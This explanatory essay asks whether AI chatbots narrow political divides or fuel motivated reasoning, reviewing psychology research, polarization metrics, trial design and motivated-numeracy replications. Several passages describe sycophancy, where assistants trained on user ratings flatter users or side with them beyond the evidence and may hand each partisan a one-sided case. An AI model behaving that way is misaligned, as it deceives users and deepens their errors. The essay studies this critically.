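# Do AI reasoning assistants reduce political polarization or strengthen motivated reasoning?

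## What the dispute is about

AI assistants, or chatbots, are products built on language models that answer questions, analyse data and write arguments in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are among the best known. People ask them political questions, including questions of fact on which the parties disagree. Philosophers, economists and journalists argue about how this affects political division. Some expect assistants to draw opponents toward the same evidence, while others fear they will give each side better arguments for what it already believes.

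Suppose two American voters disagree about a proposed ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The Democrat favours it and the Republican opposes it. Each wants to know whether such bans have cut crime elsewhere, and each gives an assistant the same figures, invented here for illustration:

| | Cities where crime fell | Cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 200 | 80 |
| No ban | 100 | 20 |

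For an experiment on politically charged data, Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, wrote out several ways of reading a table like this one. A reader can compare raw counts and find that crime fell in 200 cities with a ban and in only 100 without. A reader can also subtract and find that falls outnumber rises by 120 with a ban and by 80 without. Both methods favour the ban. Ratios favour having no ban, since among cities with a ban, crime fell in 2.5 for every one where it rose, compared with 5 for every one among cities without. Only the ratios account for the table having more than twice as many cities with a ban as without. Even the ratios don't establish the cause, because cities may pass bans when crime is already rising.

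Each voter can stop where it suits them. The Democrat can stop at the raw counts, which are all correct, and the Republican can go on to the ratios but skip the warning about causes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) found in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that people split by party over tables like this even without an assistant. An assistant might take both voters through the whole analysis, or it might give each of them the reading they hoped for. Which it does may depend largely on whether they type "did these bans cut crime?" or "show me that these bans work".

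### Polarization, motivated reasoning and sycophancy

Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a policy or a factual question, such as whether the bans cut crime. The partisan gap is the difference between the two parties' average positions on a question. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters. Issue and affective polarization can change separately. For example, our two voters might come to agree about the table and still despise each other's party.

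Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Researchers call it identity-protective cognition when the aim is to keep the beliefs that mark one's group. The Democrat, for example, may keep believing the ban worked because everyone at the campaign office believes it. Rationalization means finding reasons for a belief held on other grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe it as a bias in which something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then skews how they search for and weigh justifications.

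Developers build an AI assistant by training a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then training it further on people's ratings so that it becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer raters prefer. If raters give higher marks to answers that flatter them or take their side, this training makes agreement more likely. The tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the evidence warrants is called sycophancy. When answering, many assistants also search the web and add the results to the model's input.

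### Kunda's constraint

The hope that AI reasoning assistants will reduce polarization and the fear that they will strengthen motivated reasoning both follow from one idea in the psychology of bias. Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) reviewed many experiments and distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

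People tend to think more carefully when their goal is to be accurate. In the studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. This happened only when they knew, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify themselves.

People with directional goals, who want to reach a particular conclusion, search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combine what they find into new theories. A student who wants to believe in future academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures, and may invent reasons why a certain personality type does well at university. The student does not notice that the search was one-sided, or that the same memory also contains support for the opposite conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier writers, calls this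 an "illusion of objectivity".

The limits of this illusion are what matter for AI. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can "muster up the evidence necessary to support it". When they meet strong opposing arguments, they often have to accept an answer they dislike.

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s, when critics pointed out that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could also be explained as ordinary reasoning from different starting beliefs. A Republican who has read ten studies finding no effect of gun bans has decent grounds for doubting an eleventh that finds one. Kunda responded by specifying a mechanism, biased search, that researchers could look for. The problem has never been fully resolved, so it is hard to tell from a single partisan answer whether the reasoning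 behind it was motivated.

It is also uncertain how tight the constraint is. In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Dan Williams cites evidence of a tipping point beyond which contrary evidence forces people to give up a cherished opinion. But he observes that people find justifications even for conspiracy theories, and that they need only check a reason superficially when they have already settled on the conclusion. A justification only has to seem reasonable to the person using it.

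### The prediction that assistants narrow divides

According to Kunda's review, wanting to be accurate reduces bias only if people have a better way of reasoning, recognise it as better and can use it when they need it. Many voters who want to know whether the bans worked would never think of comparing ratios, and an assistant can supply that method on request. It can also make a preferred conclusion harder to defend for voters who do not especially want to know. Once the assistant shows the ratios and explains why they matter, the Democrat can no longer plausibly use the raw counts to justify the preferred conclusion. If the same reply gives the Republican the warning about causes, both end up with the view that the table does not support the ban and cannot show that it failed.

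Several writers now expect something like this on a large scale. Williams, who earlier described a market in rationalizations, takes a more hopeful view in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the essay's central claim that language models are "a technocratising force" which returns influence to experts after social media had handed it to the crowd. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews, who called the models an "epistemically converging" technology, and compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago, expert bodies that would gather facts and explain them to citizens. John Burn-Murdoch reached a similar view in a Financial Times column later that month, excerpted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He argues that radio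 and television gave elites and experts a near monopoly, and that chatbots probably belong with radio and television.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* explains why chatbots tend to give similar, mainstream answers. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model, their training data overlap heavily, and they hire researchers from the same few thousand people. The companies then train the models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions, and when a model is wrong, it usually errs toward the mainstream too. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* makes the same point about climate change, where users have to make a deliberate effort to get a chatbot to express doubt.

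That last qualification is the prediction's weakest point. The Argument's essay concedes in a footnote that a user can get the strongest possible case for or against any position, but replies that production is still centralized, as it was with the printing press. This is a fair reply about who controls information, but a much weaker one about polarization. If one company's model writes each of our two voters a brief for their own side, they end up as far apart as before, and perhaps further.

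The same problem arises in *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), in which the economist Lionel Page argues that everyone now has a knowledgeable companion that can check an expert's claims. Page's example is the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 based on very weak studies. Page asked ChatGPT about the drug and got a clear answer drawn from the scientific debate. Page describes the question as "simple and neutral", but a believer in the drug might have worded it differently. In a later essay, *AI and democracy* (2026), Page adds that citizens will benefit only if assistants serve each individual's interests and the companies have limited central influence over content. This conflicts with The Argument's case, in which agreement comes from a few companies with similar habits. An assistant that serves each person's interests could help them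 weigh the evidence or help them defend what they already believe.

Convergence also requires both sides to trust the models. Page accepts that language models tend to give economically left-wing and culturally liberal answers to political questions, and attributes this to the educated professionals who wrote much of the training text and to later training on human feedback. According to The Argument's essay, xAI, the maker of Grok, tried to correct for this in 2025. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew many of the changes. Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning. The episode suggests that shared training text strongly influences models' answers, which supports the prediction of convergence. It also gives the Republican a reason to discount an unwelcome answer, whatever its merits.

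### The prediction that assistants widen divides

The rival prediction starts from the other half of Kunda's account. If people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, anything that makes justifications easier to find will let them believe more of what they want.

Williams's 2022 article describes a market for justifications. Most research on motivated reasoning assumes that people justify their beliefs alone, but Williams points out that when many people want to believe the same thing, others will produce the justifications for them. Consumers want reasons to think well of their own side and badly of the other. Newspapers, broadcasters, commentators and other producers compete to supply those reasons in return for money, attention or status. Neither producers nor consumers have to think of this as a trade, and consumers accept the reasons only if they seem to be impartial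 information.

This is why Williams defines a rationalization as information that someone creates or selects to support a belief people hold for other reasons. The definition does not specify who produces the information or whether it is true, and much of it is true. Newspapers with Democratic readers give more space to Republican scandals, and newspapers with Republican readers give more space to Democratic ones, without inventing any of them. Williams compares producers to defence lawyers, some of whom are much better than others at picking the helpful facts.

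The evidence for such a market is suggestive. Williams cites findings that partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, and that people who accept a fact-checker's correction support their party no less afterwards, which suggests the false claim was not the reason for their support. Williams grants that choosing congenial news might also reflect a sensible judgment about whom to trust, and describes the article as speculative.

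It appeared some months before ChatGPT, so applying it to assistants requires a small further inference. A columnist writes for a whole readership, but an assistant can answer the exact objection a brother-in-law raised at dinner, and try again if the first answer doesn't work, at almost no cost. In the gun case, it can give the Republican the ratios and the Democrat the warning about causes. Both points are sound, so the assistant can leave each voter better able to defend their side without making a single error.

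A good objection to this is that justifications were already easy to come by. Williams notes that anybody can start a blog or a YouTube channel. If a partisan can find ten arguments for the ban in a minute, an eleventh from an assistant should change little. The prediction is more plausible where ready-made arguments are scarce, for instance with a new local bill or an unfamiliar set of figures that the voter could not have analysed unaided.

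Much then depends on what AI companies find profitable to build. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) says that these companies, unlike social media companies, have an economic incentive to spread accurate information, but acknowledges that sycophantic models could reinforce ideologues' delusions. The incentive is plausible because someone who asks an assistant about gun laws may also use it for a tax return, which they want to be right. But few people suffer any consequences for being wrong about gun laws, and users' approval ratings reward agreeable answers on that subject as much as on any other.

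Both camps may overestimate AI's effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform how people understand politics. It predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

### How to judge between them

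Researchers first have to choose a measure, because the two voters could move closer on the crime figures without changing their views on the ban, or could agree on a wrong answer. They then have to test whether people who reason well are more partisan. If so, an assistant that improves everyone's reasoning might make people more partisan too. But help from an assistant may not have the same effect as a person's own skill, so researchers also have to give some people real help with the analysis and compare them with people working alone.

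Persuasion needs separate tests, both of assistants that argue for one side and of assistants built to bring opponents together. In all these experiments the researcher decides how the assistant behaves, but in ordinary life the user decides much of it. Researchers therefore also need to find out what people ask for when nobody is directing them, and what they believe afterwards. The products need auditing too. An auditor can send matched questions from a Democrat and a Republican and compare the replies for slant and flattery, but has to repeat the audit as developers change their models.

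It makes sense to add up the effect on a country only after that. The total depends on how many people have such conversations, who they are and how long any change in their views lasts. The people who design assistants still have to decide how one should reply when a voter asks it to show that the ban worked.

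## How to measure whether a political divide has narrowed

Suppose a survey asks ten people how strongly they support a policy, from 0 for total opposition to 100 for total support. The five members of party A answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the five members of party B answer 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The party averages are 30 and 70, so the partisan gap is 40 points.

Researchers can also measure the same answers in other ways. The average distance from the midpoint is how far people are from 50 on either side, which is 20 points here. The spread of opinion is how much answers vary across everyone, ignoring party. Researchers usually measure it with the standard deviation, which is 24.5 here. Overlap is the share of each party whose answers match answers in the other. Only the two people at 50 match, one from each party, so the overlap is 20%.

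An assistant could change these people's minds in several ways:

| | Partisan gap | Average distance from 50 | Standard deviation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 24.5 | 20% |
| Everyone moves up 10 | 40 | 22 | 24.5 | 20% |
| Everyone moves halfway to their own party's average | 40 | 20 | 21.2 | 0% |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 50 | 30 | 15 | 18.4 | 20% |

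In the second row, the distance from the midpoint rises, though nobody has moved relative to anyone else. In the third, the gap and the distance stay the same, but no member of party A now agrees with any member of party B. The standard deviation still falls, so a researcher who looked only at spread would conclude that the divide had narrowed. The parties come closer together only in the last row, and the overlap does not reflect this.

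### What each measure misses

The partisan gap, the difference between the parties' average opinions, is by far the most common measure. *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization* (Mehlhaff, 2023) surveyed 322 political science articles and found that 57% used a difference between group averages, 14% used variance and about 3% used overlap. The gap doesn't measure how united each party is. Mehlhaff's alternative is the share of all variation in opinion that lies between the parties. In the example, this share rises from 67% to 89% when everyone moves halfway to their party's average. But it stays at 67% when everyone moves toward 50, so it would miss the one real convergence in the table.

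Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, describe sorting, another problem with the gap between party averages. If people get better at choosing the party that suits them, the averages move apart even though nobody has changed their mind about any policy. Young and colleagues also object to measures based on how few people give middling answers, because a country where everyone held the same strong opinion would look polarized. Average distance from the midpoint has the same flaw.

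Spread has the opposite problem because it doesn't account for groups. Young and colleagues compare a society whose members hold random views on every issue with one split into two camps that mildly disagree about everything. The first has greater spread, but the second is more polarized. Some researchers look for two peaks in the distribution instead, but Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Polarization* that one common test, the bimodality coefficient, often wrongly classifies a lopsided distribution with a single peak as divided. Such distributions are common where one camp is much larger than the other, as with vaccination.

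*What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) used surveys from 155 countries and found that spread, two-peakedness and the alignment of people's views across issues ranked countries in almost unrelated orders, with correlations between −0.31 and +0.08. The choice of question matters as much as the choice of measure. Iraq, for example, is among the least divided countries on social issues and among the most divided on commitment to democracy. In the typical country, people's social views predict almost nothing about their economic views, but in the United States the two are strongly linked, so the results of an American trial may not apply elsewhere.

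The overlap between parties depends on who counts as a member. *Mass Polarization* (Lelkes, 2016) found that the American public as a whole had not moved toward the extremes since the 1970s, but that people who called themselves Democrats or Republicans had less and less in common.

Affective polarization is measured with its own questions, usually the feeling thermometer, on which people rate the other party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Lelkes reports that Americans' ratings of their own party have held steady while their ratings of the other have fallen sharply, so researchers should report both ratings and not just the difference. A single rating may also be too crude. Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, use nine questions to separate seeing opponents as alien, wanting to avoid them and thinking them immoral, and find that the three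 relate differently to outcomes such as support for political violence. Feelings and positions can also move in opposite directions, as *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports in its title.

### Why a persuasion effect is not a depolarization effect

If everyone in the example moves up 10 points, an experimenter who compares average opinion before and after will report a 10-point effect, but the gap between the parties will still be 40 points. If everyone instead moves a quarter of the way to 50, party A rises by 5 points on average and party B falls by 5, so the gap narrows by 10 points while average opinion stays the same. The usual persuasion effect is the average of the two parties' shifts, whereas the change in the gap is party B's shift minus party A's, so neither can be calculated from the other.

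People can say a conversation changed their views without the gap between parties narrowing. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals, talked with one of six leading models and then answered again. Three quarters discussed the policies and the rest chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans barely moved (+0.03 on a 0–10 scale). The gap had narrowed by 0.31 in deliberative polls, where citizens debated such proposals with one another.

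A change in the gap is also harder to detect than an average shift. Measuring it requires comparing the effect on one party with the effect on the other, each estimated from half the sample. A trial split evenly by party therefore needs about four times as many participants to measure a change in the gap as precisely as an average shift. A small persuasion trial that finds "no effect on polarization" may have had too few participants to detect one.

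### Choices in designing a trial

What a trial can show depends on what its comparison group does. If that group does nothing between the two surveys, any difference could come from the assistant's answers or from spending ten minutes thinking about gun laws. Having the comparison group chat with a chatbot about an unrelated topic rules out the effect of using a chatbot, which Hewitt and colleagues needed to do because half of their topics were about chatbots. This still doesn't separate the effect of the assistant's arguments from the effect of thinking about the issue.

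*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a bot that steered people toward the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine. The control group discussed the same topic with a second bot, but that bot was hardly neutral, because Walter had instructed it to make people feel validated and leave more confident. If the control group's views hardened as a result, the first bot would look more effective than it is. In this trial, however, the control group's partisan gap did not change.

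Comparing an assistant with a static text containing the same arguments tests whether conversation adds anything to the information. Web search is probably the best comparison for judging how assistants affect politics, since many people would use it if they had no assistant. These comparisons answer different questions, so a trial with enough money should include several.

Researchers should record people's positions and party before the conversation. If they ask about party only afterwards, anyone who has switched sides will alter both party averages, which is the sorting problem again. Trials also need a control group, because people rarely answer a question the same way twice. If a trial excludes everyone who starts at the midpoint, as Walter's did, some of those who remain will drift toward the middle by chance, because their first answer was more extreme than usual. The same drift occurs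 in a control group, so comparing the two groups removes it, but comparing one group before and after does not. In Hewitt and colleagues' trial, for example, the spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations. The rise was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier answers (p < 0.01), but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07).

Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A bot that keeps urging moderation makes this easy to guess. Walter dealt with this by surveying the same people about a month later under a different account name, with a new layout and unrelated questions mixed in, so that it looked like another study. A delayed survey also shows whether the change lasts. But some participants drop out, and those who return may differ from those who don't. Only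 70% of Walter's participants took the second survey.

Finally, researchers should preregister their studies by publishing their measures and planned analysis before they collect data. With half a dozen measures and many policy questions, at least one result will show narrowing by chance. Walter preregistered three measures: distance from the midpoint, the gap between liberals and conservatives, and the whole distribution of answers. Hewitt and colleagues preregistered their trial but not their analysis of the partisan gap, so that result warrants a little more caution.

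### Why people can rationally diverge on the same evidence

If people move further apart after an assistant shows them the same studies, the cause may not be motivated reasoning. A long-standing objection is that they may only have started from different beliefs. Bayesian reasoning makes this objection precise. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for a claim, called a prior, and revises it according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

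*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives an example about whether the death penalty deters crime. Alice thinks it is 80% likely that it does, and 80% likely that most experts believe it doesn't. Bob holds the reverse of both opinions. They agree that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if most experts are right, but that researchers' bias makes it no better than a coin toss if most experts are wrong. Alice and Bob then read two studies, one that finds deterrence and one that doesn't.

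If the experts are right, the chance of that pair of results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mixed results therefore suggest that the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob both see this. But Alice thinks the experts doubt deterrence, so for her the results favour it:

- If the death penalty deters: 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09) = 0.174
- If it does not: 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.024

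Her new probability is 0.174 / (0.174 + 0.024), or about 88%. By the same calculation, Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%. Their probabilities have moved further apart even though they read the same two studies and made no mistakes.

The cause is their disagreement about what experts think, which an assistant could help with. If it had first convinced both of them that most experts doubt deterrence, then under the same assumptions the two studies would have raised both their beliefs in deterrence, Alice's to 92% and Bob's to 41%, narrowing the gap between them from 60 points to 51.

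Jern and colleagues built the example to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty grew more confident after reading the same conflicting studies. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the participants reasoned like Alice and Bob. Polarization may not need any bias. In the simulations in *The preference for belief, issue polarization, and echo chambers* (Baumgaertner and Justwan, 2022), people who accepted the first claim they heard from a contact could end up polarized if the news reached the two sides unevenly.

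The Bayesian defence has limits. Danenberg (2025) proves in *Bayesian Polarization* that public evidence can drive rational people apart on several issues at once, but that some stronger forms of polarization are inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning. The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that standard Bayesians can't predict which way their own beliefs will move, because if they could, they would already have changed them. His *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the example of a newcomer to politics who has no view on abortion or guns but knows that most people end up with both conservative opinions or neither. The newcomer can therefore expect to become more confident that the two conservative claims are either both true or both false, which a standard Bayesian could not. Dorst does not conclude that polarization is irrational. He argues in *Rational Polarization* that the standard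 model is too narrow.

Experimenters can distinguish motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people first answer a question with a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then see a message that the true answer is higher, or lower, and judge whether its source is truthful. A Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from the message, since a truthful source and a false one seem equally likely to have sent it. If people trust "higher" more when it suits their party, motivated reasoning is the better explanation. *Bayesian or biased?* instead compares people's revised beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would reach.

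*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) calls for examining the steps that led to a conclusion, because the conclusion alone doesn't show whether the reasoning was motivated. Transcripts of conversations with an assistant record some of those steps, such as which studies a person asked about and whether they stopped asking once they got an answer they liked.

### Agreement and accuracy

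None of the measures so far depends on who is right. Suppose the ten answers are estimates of a percentage whose true value is 80. The average error, meaning the average distance from 80, starts at 32 points.

| | Partisan gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 32 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 80 | 30 | 24 |
| Only party B moves, halfway to 80 | 45 | 28.5 |

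The gap falls by the same amount whether people move toward the midpoint or toward the truth. When they move toward the midpoint, party B, which started closer to the truth, becomes slightly less accurate. In the last row, the gap widens because only one party has accepted a correction, but people are better informed on average than if everyone had moved slightly toward 50.

Researchers can score accuracy only on questions with known answers. Baumgaertner and Justwan contrast the claim that a government ran an online influence campaign in another country's election, which fact-checkers can investigate, with the claim that the campaign decided the result, which requires knowing what would have happened without it. Similarly, anyone can check the ratios in the handgun example, but establishing cause requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Whether to ban concealed handguns also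 depends on how much a person values safety and liberty, so data alone cannot settle the question.

Young and colleagues describe the worry that very divided societies may lose their democratic institutions, as parties feel free to rewrite the rules to keep opponents out. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) quotes an older argument that widely scattered opinions make it harder to build a centrist consensus. But the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that some philanthropists see polarization as an acceptable by-product of change toward a more just world.

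Walter defends the midpoint as a natural, neutral target because people tend to agree that depolarization is worthwhile until someone names the position everyone should move to. But the midpoint depends on how the researcher writes the scale. In the Ukraine trial, it was keeping aid at its current level, which is itself a policy position. The midpoint is even harder to defend on questions of fact, because the truth may lie at one end of the scale. Trials on such questions should count a narrower gap as a success only if the average error has also fallen, and they should report each party's error separately.

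## Whether better reasoners are more biased

If people who reason well are more partisan, an assistant that improves everyone's reasoning could widen the political divide. The best-known evidence that good reasoners are more partisan comes from an experiment that Kahan and colleagues ran on 1,111 American adults in spring 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. It tested motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are better with numbers use that skill selectively and so show more political bias.

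### Gun bans and skin cream

Every participant took a nine-question numeracy test, which measures both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. Participants also gave their party and said how liberal or conservative they were. Each of them read about one fictional study and chose between two opposite conclusions. About a quarter saw this table:

| | Cities where crime fell | Cities where crime rose |
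|---|---|---|
| Ban on concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

Earlier research had shown that most people read such tables by one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, see that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, and conclude that bans work. Others compare the counts in the first column, 223 and 107, like the Democrat in the earlier handgun example. But crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128), so the cities with a ban did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

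Another quarter saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cities with a ban did better but the shortcuts made the ban look harmful. The remaining half saw the same two tables presented as a trial of a cream for skin rashes. The parties have no position on skin cream, so those answers show how well people read the table when politics is not involved.

### Two explanations of disagreement

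Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why people keep disagreeing about facts that science can investigate. The first, the science comprehension thesis, is that many people know little science and judge risks by quick impressions, so they misread the evidence or believe someone who misrepresents it. Its supporters usually recommend better science teaching or leaving decisions to expert regulators. If the thesis is right, Democrats and Republicans who are good with numbers should disagree less about the gun table than those who are not.

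The identity-protective cognition thesis attributes biased reasoning to incentives. One voter's opinion about gun bans has no effect on crime, but a voter whose opinion seems disloyal can lose the trust of friends and colleagues, and sometimes work. It therefore makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, even though everyone is worse off when whole parties do this. People who are good with numbers have the same incentive and are better at interpreting evidence to fit their group's beliefs, so the thesis predicts that they will disagree more.

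Suppose a Democrat who is good with numbers sees the table above. At first glance the ban seems to work, which the Democrat likes, so they stop there and get the answer wrong. With the headings swapped, the ban seems at first to have backfired, so the Democrat looks harder, works out the proportions and finds that it worked. A Democrat who is bad with numbers makes the same mistake with the first table but can't work out the right answer from the second. On this account, numeracy helps people only when they like the right answer.

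### What the experiment found

Of all participants, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. On the skin cream question, accuracy rose with numeracy, but even in the better half of scorers only 48% were right. Among roughly the top tenth, who answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, 75% were right about skin cream but only 57% about gun bans.

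Democrats and Republicans read the skin cream tables about equally well. For the gun ban tables, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate results for partisans who answered three numeracy questions correctly and partisans who answered seven correctly. Those with three correct were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it fit their politics than when it didn't. For those with seven correct, the gap was 45 points. When the right answer fit their politics, higher numeracy raised the chance of finding it by 21 points for Republicans and 32 for Democrats. When it didn't, the gains were 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

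When the right answer favored their side, less numerate partisans did much worse than more numerate ones. If partisans had simply ticked their side's answer without reading the table, both groups would have done equally well.

The central result, the 20-point difference between those two gaps, has a margin of error of ±16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 or as large as 36. The 75% and 57% figures are also rough, because the top tenth was only about 110 people, or about 55 for each topic.

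Kahan and colleagues were surprised to find that someone of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed crime rising under the ban than when they showed it falling. They suggest that many people, whatever their party, already expected the ban to fail.

### Why this is bad news for assistants

Kahan and colleagues concluded that better science teaching and critical thinking, however valuable, would not end disputes like this one, and that only separating the facts from group loyalty would. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that gives every voter the analytical skill of the top tenth. If the thesis is right, voters will use that skill only when the evidence looks unwelcome at first glance. The partisan gap among less numerate voters, now about 25 points, might then grow closer to 45.

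This pessimism applies only to facts that have come to signal group membership, and Kahan and colleagues stress that few have. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. The comparison between numeracy and an assistant is also imperfect, because people in the experiment decided when to stop examining the data. An assistant that always works out the proportions makes that decision for them, provided they ask it.

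### The argument over the first replication

The pessimism is warranted only if other researchers can find the effect. Ballarini and Sloman tried with 76 undergraduates at Brown University, who each solved nine problems on subjects that included gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for police. They left 21 students out of the main analysis who by chance had not seen every type of problem. The rest read data more accurately when it supported their views, but the numerate students were no more biased than the others. Ballarini and Sloman reported this in their abstract as a failure to replicate.

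Kahan objected that the study could not have detected the effect even if it was real. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the emails that followed. Sloman at first agreed that he and Ballarini had not failed to replicate any specific study, but then stood by the wording. Ballarini thought they should have chosen another word. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, wrote a reply. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, lists the reply and reports that Kahan and Peters's own replication succeeded.

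The objection concerns statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of people, so by a rough calculation, the 2013 design would have had a margin of about ±72 points with 55 participants, instead of ±16. Ballarini and Sloman analysed 206 answers from their 55 students, but even 206 different people would have given a margin of about ±37, nearly twice the size of the effect.

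Multiple answers from the same person help less than that. The psychologist Mark Brandt (2017) explains that asking one student many questions shows how that student handles different problems, but how reliably a study can compare more and less numerate students still depends on the number of students. Only 1% of these students were conservative, so the study provided almost no evidence about conservatives. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample might have been too small.

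A comment under the blog post describes an old teaching example of the same mistake. One researcher tests 60 people and finds a statistically significant effect. A second tests 20, finds a nonsignificant effect of almost the same size, and announces a failed replication.

### Later replications

Later researchers used larger samples and mostly other issues. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gun ban with a stricter border policy meant to reduce radicalization. *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy* (Hutmacher and colleagues, 2021) tested mask mandates in schools, and *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and colleagues, 2022) covered masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro,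 Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested five American issues. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) tested handgun policy again.

| Study | Participants | Issues | Did people read congenial data better? | Did numeracy enlarge that bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 US students | Guns, affirmative action, police training | Yes | No |
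| Connor and colleagues | 746 adults, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Hutmacher and colleagues | 417 Americans | School masks | Yes | No, it went with less bias |
| *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* | 1,114 Americans | Pandemic measures | No | There was no bias to enlarge |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults | Five issues | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 US adults | Gun ban | Unclear | No |

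Most replications find that partisans interpret data more accurately when it supports their views than when it contradicts them. Most do not find that numeracy enlarges this bias, though people often conflate the two claims. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker and colleagues, 2020), which varied the difficulty of the problems, also found the bias but did not find that numeracy enlarged it.

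Kahan and Peters successfully repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people, and an Australian study of 504 people by Nurse and Grant found motivated numeracy about climate change. Stagnaro and colleagues count the Australian study as the only independent success, against six failures and three mixed results. The failures include a study by Lind and colleagues on the effects of taking in refugees. The mixed results include a study by Strömbäck and colleagues and the largest replication, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) by Persson and colleagues. It tested 3,000 people and, according to Yu and Opfer, found no general link between numeracy and bias.

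In 2020, Connor and colleagues had counted four successes, including a study by Washburn and Skitka that found bias among both liberals and conservatives on guns, health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. The two counts may differ partly because a study can reproduce the first finding without the second.

### The strongest test

The study by Stagnaro and colleagues answers Kahan's objections most fully. They preregistered it and used a panel that represents the whole US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the sample would be representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, with the original numbers. Only about half of the people in the 2013 experiment had read a political table, so the new study had about four times as many people who did.

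People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the right answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by almost the same amount whether the right answer suited their politics (0.111 on the study's scale) or not (0.110). On gun control alone, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This reverses the 2013 finding that more numerate people were more biased, but the link with numeracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). On taxation, bias tended to rise with numeracy, as in 2013, but that link was not significant either (p = 0.069). With fewer than 500 people per issue, these opposite results are probably due to chance.

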